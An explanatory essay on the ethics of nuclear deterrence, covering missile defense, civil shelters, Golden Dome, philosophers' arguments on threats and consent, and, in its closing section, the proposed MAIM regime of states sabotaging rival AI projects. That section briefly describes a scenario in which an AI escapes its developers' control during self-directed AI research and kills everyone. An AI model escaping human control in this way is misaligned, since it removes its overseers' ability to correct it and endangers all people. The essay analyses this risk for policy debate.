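A partial shield helps the side that strikes first much more than the side that waits. Suppose two rivals have 1,000 warheads each, and one has a shield that can stop 100. If the other side strikes first, 900 warheads get through and the shield makes little difference. If the shielded side strikes first and destroys 850 of its rival's warheads, only 150 are left to fire back, and the shield stops all but 50. The rival could reasonably see the shield as preparation for a first strike, and might build more missiles or fire early in a crisis.

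President Nixon accepted much of this argument in March 1969. The previous administration had intended to place interceptors near some cities, and he moved the planned sites to missile fields. The White House transcript *Press Conference No. 4* (1969) records two reasons. A heavy defense of cities would look "more provocative" to Moscow, and it would not work well enough, since even the most optimistic projections left 30 to 40 million Americans dead. Missile fields needed much less protection, because a defense had only to save enough missiles to make retaliation certain.

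Nixon added that 30 to 40 million deaths would be less than half the toll without a defense. By his own figures, a shield over the cities would have made Americans safer unless it more than doubled the chance of nuclear war. Soviet planners could have reduced the benefit by building more warheads, and Nixon's advisers expected them to respond. Still, some people found the policy hard to accept because a defense could have saved so many lives. The strategist Donald Brennan, who popularized the acronym MAD to mock the doctrine, thought it perverse for a government to choose to leave its own people exposed. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, had made a similar point in 1967, saying that missile defenses were meant to save lives.

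Soviet negotiators had changed their view by November 1969. Burr (2000), in *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago*, published declassified records in which their chief delegate warned that even a thin defense might grow into one that made a first strike possible. The same records show that fear of instability was only part of the American motive. Scientists advising the White House doubted the system would work, the system's contractors believed its radars could not tell warheads from decoys, and Congress would pay for only a few sites around missile fields.

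The treaty banned any nationwide defense and allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. In his letter submitting the treaty to the president, Secretary of State William Rogers described limits on defenses as a way to reduce the risk of nuclear war (State Department, 1972). In 1974 the two governments cut the allowance to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, which covered the government and millions of ordinary residents. The United States kept its site in North Dakota, which protected missiles. It became fully operational in September 1975, and Congress soon voted to close it.

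It is hard to say whether the bargain made people safer. Burr thinks the treaty prevented a race to build defenses but may have slowed the competition in offensive weapons only slightly. Both countries added thousands of warheads in the following decade, so people remained exposed while the threat to them grew. But without the treaty, a race in defenses might have led to still more warheads and more nervous governments. The treaty did not limit fallout shelters, so both countries could have sheltered many more people without breaking it.

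### Shelters in Europe

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made European governments take civil defense seriously again. In late 2024 Sweden sent a new edition of its guide *In Case of Crisis or War* to every household, and in 2025 the European Commission urged households throughout the European Union to keep supplies for at least 72 hours. Most of this preparation is for conventional missiles, drones, cyberattacks and power cuts, which are far more likely than a nuclear attack. Shelters that protect people from bombing can also reduce their exposure to fallout, so they may lower the risk to individuals in both conventional and nuclear war.

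Countries that kept building shelters after the Cold War now have a large advantage over those that stopped. These approximate figures are from around 2025:

| Country | Shelter places | Residents | Places per 100 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 9 million | 9 million | 100 |
| Finland | 4.8 million | 5.6 million | 86 |
| Sweden | 7 million | 10.6 million | 66 |
| Norway | 2.5 million | 5.6 million | 45 |
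| Germany | 0.48 million | 84 million | 0.6 |

The figures count shelter places, but many of the shelters need repairs. Norway stopped requiring shelters in new buildings in 1998, and its government announced in January 2025 that it would require them again in large new buildings. In 2025 Germany's civil protection agency proposed adding a million places quickly by adapting tunnels, underground stations, garages and basements. Even then, the country would have places for fewer than 2 percent of its residents. A Polish law that took effect in January 2025 requires the government to spend at least 0.3 percent of national income on civil protection each year, or roughly 70 euros per resident.

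### Golden Dome

The United States has put its effort into interceptors instead. It left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and built a small system against countries such as North Korea. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger one, now called Golden Dome. The order, published in the Federal Register as *The Iron Dome for America* (2025), promises to defend citizens against any foreign aerial attack, including by Russia and China. It also promises to guarantee the country's second-strike capability, and asks the Pentagon for a "prioritized set of locations" to defend against strikes on cities and other civilian targets.

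The first stage has a narrower purpose. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, said this stage would focus on attacks by "rogue" nations and on "coercive decapitation", meaning a surprise attack on the country's leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). It is due in 2028 and relies mostly on existing equipment. A second stage, with newer technology, is due in 2035. Protecting leaders could deter a surprise attack, for the same reasons the old bunkers could, and interceptors around Washington would protect its residents too. But the first stage would do much less for people in Houston or Phoenix.

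*Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that at a Senate hearing on September 29, Angus King said nationwide coverage appeared to be "not in the cards" and asked "who is protected and who isn't?" The Golden Dome program's office declined to comment.

The CBO, Congress's nonpartisan budget office, estimates that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, or about $175 per American each year. Guetlein says his design will cost $185 billion over ten years, or about $54 per American each year. The two estimates probably describe different systems. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, CBO's version includes $743 billion for 7,800 satellites carrying interceptors, to stop up to ten long-range missiles launched at nearly the same time. The full system could fully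 engage an attack by a country such as North Korea, but a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm it.

Guetlein told Breaking Defense (2026) that the obstacle to interceptors in space is cost, not physics, and that the Pentagon will drop them if they are too expensive. The physicists Lamb and Grego (2026) reject both the engineering case and the financial one in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*. The program has received nearly $25 billion, and its managers still aim for a first working capability by the summer of 2028, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Senators have proposed another $9.4 billion for 2027, but Congress has not settled the budget.

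The old objection to missile defense also applies to Golden Dome. Chomsky reports in *Congressional Budget Office estimates Golden Dome missile defense system* that CBO expects such a system might deter or defeat small raids by Russia or China, but could also lead them to launch larger ones. The most likely benefit for ordinary Americans is protection from a few missiles fired by North Korea or launched by accident. If Russia or China responded with more warheads, people in places without interceptors would bear much of the added danger.

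## Asking whether people may be exposed to this risk and who decides

In the long-war example, the deterrent cuts an average resident's yearly risk of death from 60 to 33 in 100,000 by threatening the people of the neighboring country. If a nuclear war would kill 30 percent of them too, and the long conventional war 1 percent, the deterrent raises their yearly risk from 20 to 31 in 100,000. Most of them have little say in whether their government invades anyone. Even if the deterrent saves lives overall, that doesn't settle whether a government may put its neighbors in this danger, or whether its own citizens have agreed to the danger they face.

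### The charge that deterrence takes hostages

The philosopher Steven Lee argued in the 1980s that nuclear deterrence, like kidnapping, threatens some people in order to control others, since a threat to the people of Moscow is meant to control a few men in the Kremlin. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer compared deterrence to a police force that tried to prevent murder by threatening to kill murderers' families and friends. He thought such a policy would be immoral even if the police never killed anyone.

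Walzer also saw that people put up with the nuclear threat because, unlike a kidnapper's captives, they weren't locked up. People in Moscow and Chicago went to work and raised children under it, mostly without thinking about it. Hendrickson's *In Defense of Realism* recounts that Walzer reluctantly accepted deterrence. "We threaten evil in order not to do it," Walzer wrote, and he thought the threat defensible compared with the deed. He called the nuclear danger a permanent "supreme emergency", his term for a threat so grave and close that a state may break the ordinary rules of war.

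The philosopher McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, sets out the moral charge against deterrence as an argument with three premises:

1. It would be wrong to use nuclear weapons in the ways that a government must threaten in order to deter.
2. It is wrong to intend to do something wrong, even if the intention is conditional, meaning that one will act only if something else happens.
3. Deterrence works only if somebody has such a conditional intention.

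If all three are true, deterrence is wrong even if it never fails. McMahan opposes nuclear deterrence, but he thinks this is a bad argument against it.

McMahan accepts the premise about use. In *The Logic of Deterrence*, Kenny asks whether any use of nuclear weapons is both morally justified and extensive enough to deter. A strike on a remote base might be justified, but McMahan points out that threatening a small strike deters largely because the strike might lead to a much bigger one. Retaliation after an all-out attack would also come too late to save the people it was supposed to protect. It might stop the attackers from dominating the postwar world, but only by killing millions of people who had not ordered the attack.

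### Whether it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do

The premise about intentions sounds obvious. If a man plans a murder but arrives to find that his victim has just died of a heart attack, we think almost as badly of him as if he had committed the murder. We would think the same of a man who resolved to kill his neighbor at the next insult, even if the insult never came.

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the American philosopher Gregory Kavka argues that it can be right to intend something that would be wrong to do. He describes a defender who can probably prevent a terrible injustice only by intending to harm innocent people in return. The intention would very likely work, and the harm threatened is roughly no greater than the harm prevented. Kavka concludes that the defender should form the intention, although carrying it out would be wrong. Most intentions matter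 because they lead to actions, but this one can itself prevent the attack, in which case the defender never has to act on it.

A rational and morally good person cannot sincerely intend to do something they know they would have decisive reasons not to do. So to intend retaliation, the defender may have to become a worse person, for instance by learning to care more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka adds that a government that already intends to retaliate might do wrong by reforming itself.

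Kavka's argument depends on the intention to retaliate being very likely to prevent the attack. If deterrence adds a substantial chance of accidental war, or if the attack was never likely, the exception may not apply. Kavka expected few real cases to meet all the conditions, though he thought the nuclear standoff might.

McMahan also challenges the ban on wrongful intentions. If the ban has exceptions, a defender of deterrence can claim that preventing a nuclear war is one of them, and the dispute is then about consequences. If it has no exceptions, threatening to retaliate is just as wrong as killing millions of people, which hardly anyone believes. The American Catholic bishops did not seem to believe it. In 1983 they condemned any intention to kill innocent people as part of deterrence, but they accepted deterrence under strict conditions and did not call for unilateral disarmament.

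McMahan also imagines two threatened countries. Sinceria's leaders firmly intend to retaliate if attacked. Incertia's leaders have scruples and refuse to decide, but they know they might launch under pressure. Enemies sense the hesitation, so Incertia is more likely to be attacked. Suppose Sinceria faces a 0.1 percent yearly chance of attack and would retaliate nine times out of ten, while Incertia faces a 1 percent chance and would retaliate half the time. Incertia is then more than five times as likely to use its weapons in a given year (0.5 percent against 0.09 percent), yet under the premise about intentions, only Sinceria does wrong.

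### Whether a bluff escapes the charge

A leader could threaten retaliation while secretly planning never to carry it out. Kavka doubts that a large government could keep such a secret from spies and leakers. McMahan adds that a president's private decision would not be enough, because the crews in silos and submarines must be ready to fire when ordered. Training them to bluff as well would soon expose the secret. A candidate could not campaign on a promise to bluff either, because the promise would reveal the plan.

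McMahan then imagines a ruler who alone can release the weapons, knows that he never would, and saves millions of lives by bluffing. His officers still have the conditional intention, so the three premises imply that the policy is wrong, but McMahan thinks the ruler would have a duty to adopt it. McMahan concludes that real deterrence is objectionable because of the risk that somebody will use the weapons.

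Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, separates intention from risk by imagining a shield that sends half of all incoming missiles back to the enemy's launch sites, many of which are near cities. The country that owns the shield needs no nuclear weapons and has no plan to retaliate, yet enemy civilians could face the same risk as under an ordinary nuclear threat. If the risk is the same, the shield and the threat are equally bad to anyone who judges policies only by their outcomes.

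Dworkin, who thinks that using nuclear weapons and threatening to use them are both wrong, disagrees. He holds that it also matters how a government takes other people's interests into account in its decisions. The shield would protect its owner just as well if nobody lived near the launch sites, whereas a threat against cities works because people live in them. This is a good reason to judge the two governments differently, but a family living beside a launch site has the same chance of dying in either case.

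### Whether a risk wrongs people it never harms

McMahan reworks the case against deterrence so that it rests on risk. He argues that, other things being equal, it is wrong to risk doing something terrible or to support a policy that may lead others to do it in one's name. Citizens who vote for nuclear deterrence accept a chance that their government will kill millions of innocent people on their behalf.

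Most people think a driver who races past a school wrongs the children even if he hits nobody, so deterrence may wrong the people it puts at risk even though, as Walzer observes, it leaves its hostages free and unhurt. We accept the risk that ordinary drivers pose to children because it is small, the children's families benefit from driving too, and everyone follows much the same rules. An assessor can ask whether deterrence meets the same conditions.

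The people under threat may benefit from deterrence. In the opening example, the neighbor's residents are safer with the deterrent if the long war would kill more than about 1.6 percent of them. The Soviet Union lost roughly 27 million people in the Second World War, about one in seven, so its citizens had much to gain from avoiding another war on that scale. A hostage gains nothing from being held, so the comparison with hostages is weaker wherever deterrence prevents large wars.

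People in countries outside the dispute have a stronger complaint. McMahan (1991), in *War and Peace*, points out that NATO made an attack on Western Europe more dangerous for Moscow by making it more likely to grow into a global nuclear war. That put the whole world at risk for the sake of West Europeans. He asks how Americans and Europeans would feel if the states of the Middle East built huge nuclear arsenals and endangered everyone else over their own conflicts. If Americans and Europeans would be right to object, people elsewhere can object to the existing arsenals.

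McMahan takes this objection to create only a presumption against deterrence, which could give way if abandoning deterrence would be much worse. He doubts that it would be, since he thinks deterrence makes a large nuclear war more likely. In his view, defenders of deterrence must show that its benefits outweigh this risk.

### Nye's case for accepting deterrence on conditions

Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, ran nuclear nonproliferation policy in the Carter administration and wondered whether his work was morally justified. His main conclusion in *Nuclear Ethics* (1986) was that people may morally accept nuclear deterrence if governments meet certain conditions. *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (Nye, 2023) keeps that conclusion.

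Nye judges a policy by its intentions, its means and its consequences. He gives most weight to consequences, including the long-term damage done by breaking good rules. He finds it hard to accept the maxim that one should do right though the world perish, since nuclear weapons might destroy it. His conditions are to treat self-defense as a just but limited cause, never to treat nuclear weapons as normal, to minimize harm to innocent people, to reduce the risk of war in the near term and to rely less on nuclear weapons over time.

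A threat deters only if there is some chance that the state will use the weapons, but making them easier to use makes a catastrophe more likely. Nye calls this the usability paradox. He thinks a small chance is enough to deter. He therefore prefers keeping American troops in South Korea to keeping nuclear weapons there, because an attack that killed American soldiers would draw in the United States.

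Nye uses a calculation from the physicist Richard Garwin to show that people could live with deterrence for a very long time. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent this year and falls by 20 percent each year, the yearly chances (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ...) never add up to more than 5 percent. If the chance fell by only 5 percent a year, the overall chance of war would be about 18 percent.

Garwin's 80 percent would require the yearly risk to drop by nearly nine-tenths within a decade. The war in Ukraine, the fighting between India and Pakistan and the growth of China's arsenal make it hard to believe that the risk is falling that fast. Nye's case is therefore stronger as an argument for reducing the risk than as a defense of the arsenals as they are.

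The political scientist Scott Sagan, who worked with Nye in the 1980s, supports Nye's practical steps but wants to change the targets. In *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, Sagan (2023) proposes that the United States stop threatening populations altogether, even in reprisal for an attack on American cities. Like Payne, he would instead threaten what dictators value most, including their armies and their hold on power, and he would use conventional weapons wherever they would suffice.

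Someone told Sagan privately that reducing civilian deaths would weaken deterrence. He replies that a government that counts on those deaths to deter can no longer call them collateral damage. His proposal would answer much of the charge that deterrence holds civilians hostage, because it would threaten the people whose behavior it is meant to change. But it would share the weaknesses of counterforce targeting, since the strikes could still kill many civilians, and Sagan accepts that the threat may make a rival fear a first strike.

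Joan Rohlfing of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that campaigns to reduce nuclear dangers, thinks deterrence cannot meet Nye's conditions. In *The Myth of "Just" Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), she argues that a credible threat requires governments to plan, build and rehearse for nuclear war, which normalizes the weapons. Critics object that measures to reduce the risk, such as taking missiles off high alert or promising never to strike first, would weaken the threat. Rohlfing also asks whether any man-made risk to civilization is acceptable.

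Her point about blocked reforms is the strongest objection to Nye, because his calculation requires the risk to keep falling. But she has not shown that the world would be safer while it was trying to abolish nuclear weapons. Nye warns that nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to build them, and that a state that disarmed alone might tempt an aggressor. Rohlfing thinks modern monitoring could enforce a ban, but nine governments that distrust one another would have to agree to it.

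Others think giving up the weapons would be the immoral choice. Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, calls deterring nuclear war a moral imperative in New Paradigms Forum's *Russia, China, and the Challenges of Asymmetry in Nuclear Ethics*. Michael May, a former director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, is less comfortable with deterrence. In *Morality and Nuclear Weapons*, a collection of essays by people who have worked on deterrence, edited by Roberts (2023), he credits it with preventing nuclear war during the Cold War. But he writes that it holds the adversary's entire population hostage and accepts a similar risk at home, and that however necessary it is, it cannot be considered moral by itself.

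### What citizens have agreed to

A government can argue that its citizens accept the risk by electing it. Voters in the United States, Britain and France have repeatedly chosen parties that support nuclear weapons. But an election settles many issues at once, and a voter may support a candidate despite their nuclear policy. Children cannot vote. War plans are also secret, and Americans voted in 1964 without access to the Joint Chiefs' estimates of how many people a full attack would kill.

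Voters also have no part in the most important decision, whether to use nuclear weapons. An American president can order a nuclear attack without the approval of Congress, the cabinet or the military. Officers check that the order comes from the president, but nobody has the job of deciding whether it is wise. *Reviving Nuclear Ethics* (Doyle 2010) cites the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who calls nuclear arsenals "intrinsically despotic" because decisions that have to be made within minutes or hours leave no time for democratic debate.

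The literary scholar Elaine Scarry develops this argument in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). The American Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and Scarry reads the Second Amendment, on the right to bear arms, as spreading the nation's military power across the whole population. A conventional war needs legislators to vote for it and many soldiers to fight in it, and the soldiers can refuse, but a president can start a nuclear war with the help of a few crews. Scarry concludes that nuclear weapons have taken away the public's power to decide on war and are therefore incompatible with democracy.

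Defenders of the present system reply that deterrence depends on speed and secrecy. If a president had to wait for a vote, an enemy might hope to destroy Washington before Congress could meet. If the government published its targets, an enemy would know what to protect. Doyle describes a broader "security-first" argument that a government may do what survival requires, even against public opinion, because no democracy can rationally will its own destruction.

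The need for speed is a strong argument for letting a president order nuclear retaliation alone, but a much weaker one for letting a president start a nuclear war alone. Since 2016 some members of Congress have proposed a law that would forbid a president to use nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized it. The president could still answer a nuclear attack at once. The law would return part of the decision to Congress, though it might worry allies who count on an American threat to strike first. Even retaliation need not always be fast, since missiles on submarines would survive an attack.

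Secrecy also covers more than it needs to. A government has good reason to hide its launch codes and submarine positions, but *Reconsidering the Morality of Deterrence* (Steinbruner and Wigg-Stevenson, 2012) points out that classification also shields the procedures for controlling the weapons from independent scrutiny. Voters cannot knowingly accept a risk that nobody outside the government can examine.

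Some officials have tried to restrain a president themselves. Sagan credits Defense Secretary James Mattis with slowing some of Donald Trump's rashest military orders during his first term. He also says that General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking officer, told commanders after the 2020 election to check with him before acting on any order to use force. Milley's instruction may have made the public safer, but he was not an elected official.

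### Roger Fisher's proposal

In 1981 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, suggested a different check in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Surgeons would implant a capsule containing the launch codes beside the heart of a volunteer, who would accompany the president everywhere, carrying a butcher's knife. To fire the weapons, the president would first have to kill the volunteer with his own hands and cut out the capsule. Fisher wrote that friends in the Pentagon were horrified, because having to kill someone might distort the president's judgment and keep him from ever launching.

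Fisher wanted to show how much official language hides. A president who orders "option four" from a briefing book does not have to look at anyone he is killing. If killing one willing person seems unbearable and killing tens of millions of strangers does not, the decision is being presented badly.

The proposal would also weaken the threat. An enemy who thought the president could not kill the volunteer might expect no retaliation, though a president reluctant to kill the volunteer might be the kind of leader people want. Disgust at using a knife is also different from moral judgment, since a surgeon has to overcome it to save a life. Still, if a president would refuse to launch once the deaths became real to him, as Fisher's friends feared, the public's safety under deterrence depends partly on enemies believing that the deaths will not become real to him.

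### Whether the public is more cautious than governments

Survey experiments, in which researchers give different groups slightly different versions of a story, suggest that ordinary people may not be much more reluctant than their leaders to use nuclear weapons. If so, it is less clear that giving the public more control would reduce the danger.

In a 2015 survey, published in 2017, Sagan and the political scientist Benjamin Valentino presented more than 600 Americans with an imaginary war. Iran attacks an American ship, killing about 2,400 people. The United States invades in response, but the invasion stalls. The president can either fight on to Tehran, losing 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear weapon on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, to force a surrender.

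| Version of the story | Preferred the strike on the city |
|---|---|
| Nuclear strike kills 100,000 civilians | 56% |
| Nuclear strike kills 2 million civilians | 48% |
| Conventional bombing kills 100,000 civilians | 67% |
| Nuclear strike kills 100,000 civilians, but a compromise peace is possible | 40% |

When asked whether they would approve if the president had already ordered the nuclear strike, 59 percent of respondents said yes, whether it killed 100,000 civilians or 2 million. The groups were small, so a difference of eight points between two versions could be due to chance. But chance is less likely to explain why a twentyfold increase in civilian deaths changed the answers less than offering a way to make peace did.

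In an earlier experiment, published in 2013, Daryl Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about destroying a terrorist nuclear laboratory in Syria. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when conventional weapons would work equally well, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino later found a similar willingness to use nuclear weapons in Britain, France and Israel.

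People answering a survey bear no responsibility for the outcome and see no pictures of the dead. Officials may well behave differently in a real crisis too, but the evidence suggests they are more cautious. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied Cold War wargames in which American officials and experts played the leaders, and found them reluctant to use nuclear weapons even when the scenario pushed them toward it. But officials do not always agree. Sagan describes a wargame under President Obama in which Russia fired one nuclear missile at a NATO base in the Baltics. One group of officials responded with conventional weapons, while more senior officials chose a nuclear strike on Belarus, which had taken no part in the attack.

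Attitudes to owning nuclear weapons differ from attitudes to using them. In polls from 2008 that Doyle cites, 55 percent of British people and 58 percent of French people favored complete nuclear disarmament, though both governments kept their arsenals. But a person can want every country to disarm and still want their own to keep its weapons until the others do.

More public control would therefore make deterrence more democratic but not necessarily safer, especially for foreigners. The people of Mashhad had no say in Sagan and Valentino's experiment, and they would have none in a real American decision.

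### A test of consent

An assessor can put four questions to each group of people that a deterrence policy affects:

1. **Who gains?** Compare the group's risk of death, and its risk of conquest, with and without the policy.
2. **Who is exposed?** Name the people who would die if the policy failed, including those in other countries.
3. **Who was asked?** Count a vote or a hearing only if people could learn roughly what the risk was.
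4. **Who could refuse?** Someone who can object but cannot change the policy, or afford to move away, has not really had a choice.

The table applies the test to the long-war example, using a democracy with silos and the invented figures from earlier calculations.

| Group | Yearly risk of death per 100,000, without and with the deterrent | Asked? | Could refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average resident | 60, then 33 | In elections, with the plans secret | Only as part of a majority |
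| Resident near the silos | 60, then 93 | In elections and local hearings | By moving away, if they can afford to |
| Resident of the hostile neighbor | 20, then 31 | No | No |
| Resident of a distant neutral country | 0, then 5 | No | No |

Consent matters most for groups that a policy makes less safe. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient without consent because the treatment is for the patient's own good, and a deterrent that makes the average resident safer has a similar defense. That defense does not apply to people near the silos, in the neighboring country or in the neutral one, because the risk is not for their own good. To justify exposing them, a government needs to show that the policy prevents a much greater harm and that no safer policy would prevent it. Where it can, it should also reduce their risk by moving targets, building shelters or taking weapons off alert.

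Neutral countries have tried to refuse this risk. By 2022, according to Nye, 91 states had signed a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of them had any. Their signatures do not bind the nine governments that have nuclear weapons.

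## Working out what a threat to sabotage AI projects protects

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, which introduced MAIM, the regime of mutual sabotage threats. They argued that the great powers already live under something like it, because each can spy on the others' AI projects and damage them.

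Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang usually describe the danger that MAIM would reduce as a threat to the survival of states, but in one of their two main scenarios it also threatens everyone's survival.

### Two ways a rival's project could be a threat

If a rival state builds superintelligence and loses control of it, "survival is threatened," Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write in a passage quoted in Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They draw the same conclusion if the rival keeps control and the AI is powerful. The passage does not specify whose survival they mean, and the answer differs between the two cases.

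In the first case, the rival keeps control of its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that a state with the only superhuman scientists and engineers could develop new weapons faster than anyone else could respond. It might even find a way around nuclear deterrence, which would let it "obliterate its rivals and seize total geopolitical power". They add that American promises to use such a system peacefully would not reassure Russia.

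The first thing at risk in this case is a state's independence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), political scientist Jason Ross Arnold explains that an "existential threat" in national security can mean that a country loses its powers, which is bad for its people but "not quite as bad as species death".

How bad losing an AI race would be for a country's people depends on how the winner uses its lead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare the gap in power between winner and loser to the one between the Conquistadors and the Aztecs. Central Mexico lost most of its people in the century after the Spanish conquest, largely to epidemics. But a state that used its lead only to dictate terms of trade would take away other governments' freedom of action and might kill hardly anyone.

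Now suppose the rival loses control of its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is most likely during an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. In the worst case the resulting AI would kill everyone, so protecting a state would also mean protecting its people. The residents of the country that built the AI would be in as much danger as anyone else, and a foreign government that stopped the project might save their lives. This is the best argument that MAIM could protect people as well as governments. It depends on how likely such a project is to escape control and whether sabotage would stop it.

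### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to respond to a threatening project step by step. Their escalation ladder runs from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI facilities and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating slowly gives the rival several chances to stop. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, points out in *Refining MAIM* that it also shows the attacker whether a milder step is enough.

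The lower rungs of the ladder are deterrence by denial, and the top rung is deterrence by punishment. An attack low on the ladder mostly delays the project and costs its owners money, though it may also hurt bystanders. A threat at the top covers the rest of the country and puts ordinary people in much the same position as a nuclear threat does.

The paper also proposes measures to keep this threat from starting a war by accident. States would discuss in advance which projects they could not accept and how they would respond. They would build data centers away from cities and open their projects to inspection. They would avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a rival saw it as preparation to race, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defenses. They would also learn to tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones, to avoid "maiming datacenters that merely run consumer-facing AI services".

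Only some of these measures protect people directly. Fewer people live near a data center in the desert than near one in a suburb, and a government that can recognize a harmless project has no reason to attack it. The other measures help the public by making governments less nervous, so their value depends on how much of the danger comes from that nervousness.

### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

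The name MAIM resembles MAD, but Hendrycks and Khoja stress that the two work differently. MAD depends on retaliation, whereas a state that follows MAIM acts before the event it fears. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off the response | A nuclear attack | A project that might bring dominance or escape control |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before anyone completes the project |
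| First target | The attacker's country, including its forces, leaders or cities | The AI project |
| What both sides must keep | Weapons that can survive a first strike | Projects that the other side can see and damage |
| What the first response needs | Certainty that an attack has happened | A judgment about what a project will become |

The third row favors MAIM for ordinary people, because its first response damages a computer system, while MAD's may kill millions. The last row favors MAD, because a government rarely has trouble recognizing that a city has exploded but could easily misjudge a research project in another country.

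In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear retaliation dependable and check whether MAIM has them. They find that it lacks a clear red line, a visible attack, a known attacker and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: whether a state could still respond after being attacked, whether its response would work, and whether anyone could keep control of the weapon.

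Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this list is the wrong test, because it judges a plan for prevention by the standards of retaliation. A state can sabotage a project without having been attacked first, so it needs no surviving force. It also doesn't matter whether the victim can identify the saboteur, since the risk of sabotage discourages the project either way. They are right that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation by the state that attacks first. But the victim may retaliate, and Wildeford and Delaney note that the Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore decide that attacking an American project was more dangerous than letting it continue.

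Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, thinks that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD. He believes the Cold War did not become a direct war because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals acted might also be able to block their attacks, so each side would have a reason to hurry, as in the example of two rivals with five warheads on every missile.

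Hendrycks and Khoja believe an unregulated race would give states the same motive anyway, and that agreed steps would reduce it. Mazarr doubts that the motive is strong today. He writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If he is right, declaring a policy of sabotage could create some of the fear it is supposed to manage. In Hendrycks and Khoja's view, the fear will come as AI improves, and governments will need rules for it by then.

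### Seeing a rival's progress

MAIM requires each government to know roughly how far the other has got. Arnold lists four obstacles:

1. **The visible signs can mislead.** Chips, computing power and data centers are the easiest things to count, but better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, R1, that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones, and senior officials in Washington professed surprise.
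2. **Progress can come in bursts.** A laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it, or lose control of it, before a foreign agency understood what had happened.
3. **The work is spread out.** Dozens of sites and teams may contribute to progress, and leading Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate than American ones.
4. **Watching looks like stealing.** A spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it.

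A state could mistake an ordinary project for a threat or overlook a real one. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States sabotages the project and China retaliates. In his example of a miss, American agencies overlook a powerful new kind of model, and China gets superintelligence first.

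False alarms can outnumber real ones even if the spies are good. Suppose that 2 of every 100 large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and that an agency flags 90 percent of them and 5 percent of the harmless projects. For every 100 projects, it would flag 1.8 real bids and 4.9 harmless projects on average, so about 27 percent of its alarms would be real.

Whether a government should act on an alarm like that depends on how bad it thinks each possible mistake would be. If it thinks missing a real bid is nine times as bad as attacking a harmless project, it should attack whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 10 percent, so a 27 percent chance would be enough. A resident who thought the two mistakes equally bad would want it to wait until the chance passed 50 percent. Residents may well disagree with their government in this way if the danger is foreign domination, which threatens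 officials' power more certainly than it threatens residents' lives. If the danger is an AI that kills everyone, residents have as much to fear from a miss as officials do and may also prefer the lower threshold.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM, because governments would misjudge each other's projects with or without a theory of deterrence. This is a fair point, since MAIM should be compared with a world in which frightened governments improvise, and that world might be worse. Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND fear that MAIM would make that world worse still. They expect each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

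### Where to draw the red line

Even a government that could see everything would need to decide which development justified sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja point to the intelligence recursion. They write that disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation without human help.

Abecassis thinks this line comes too late. By the time a state has AI systems able to start a recursion, it has already done nearly everything needed to cross the line, and its rivals would have little time to notice and respond. He also thinks the line is blurred, because each new model speeds up AI research a little more and no single step clearly crosses it. A state could therefore advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a fight.

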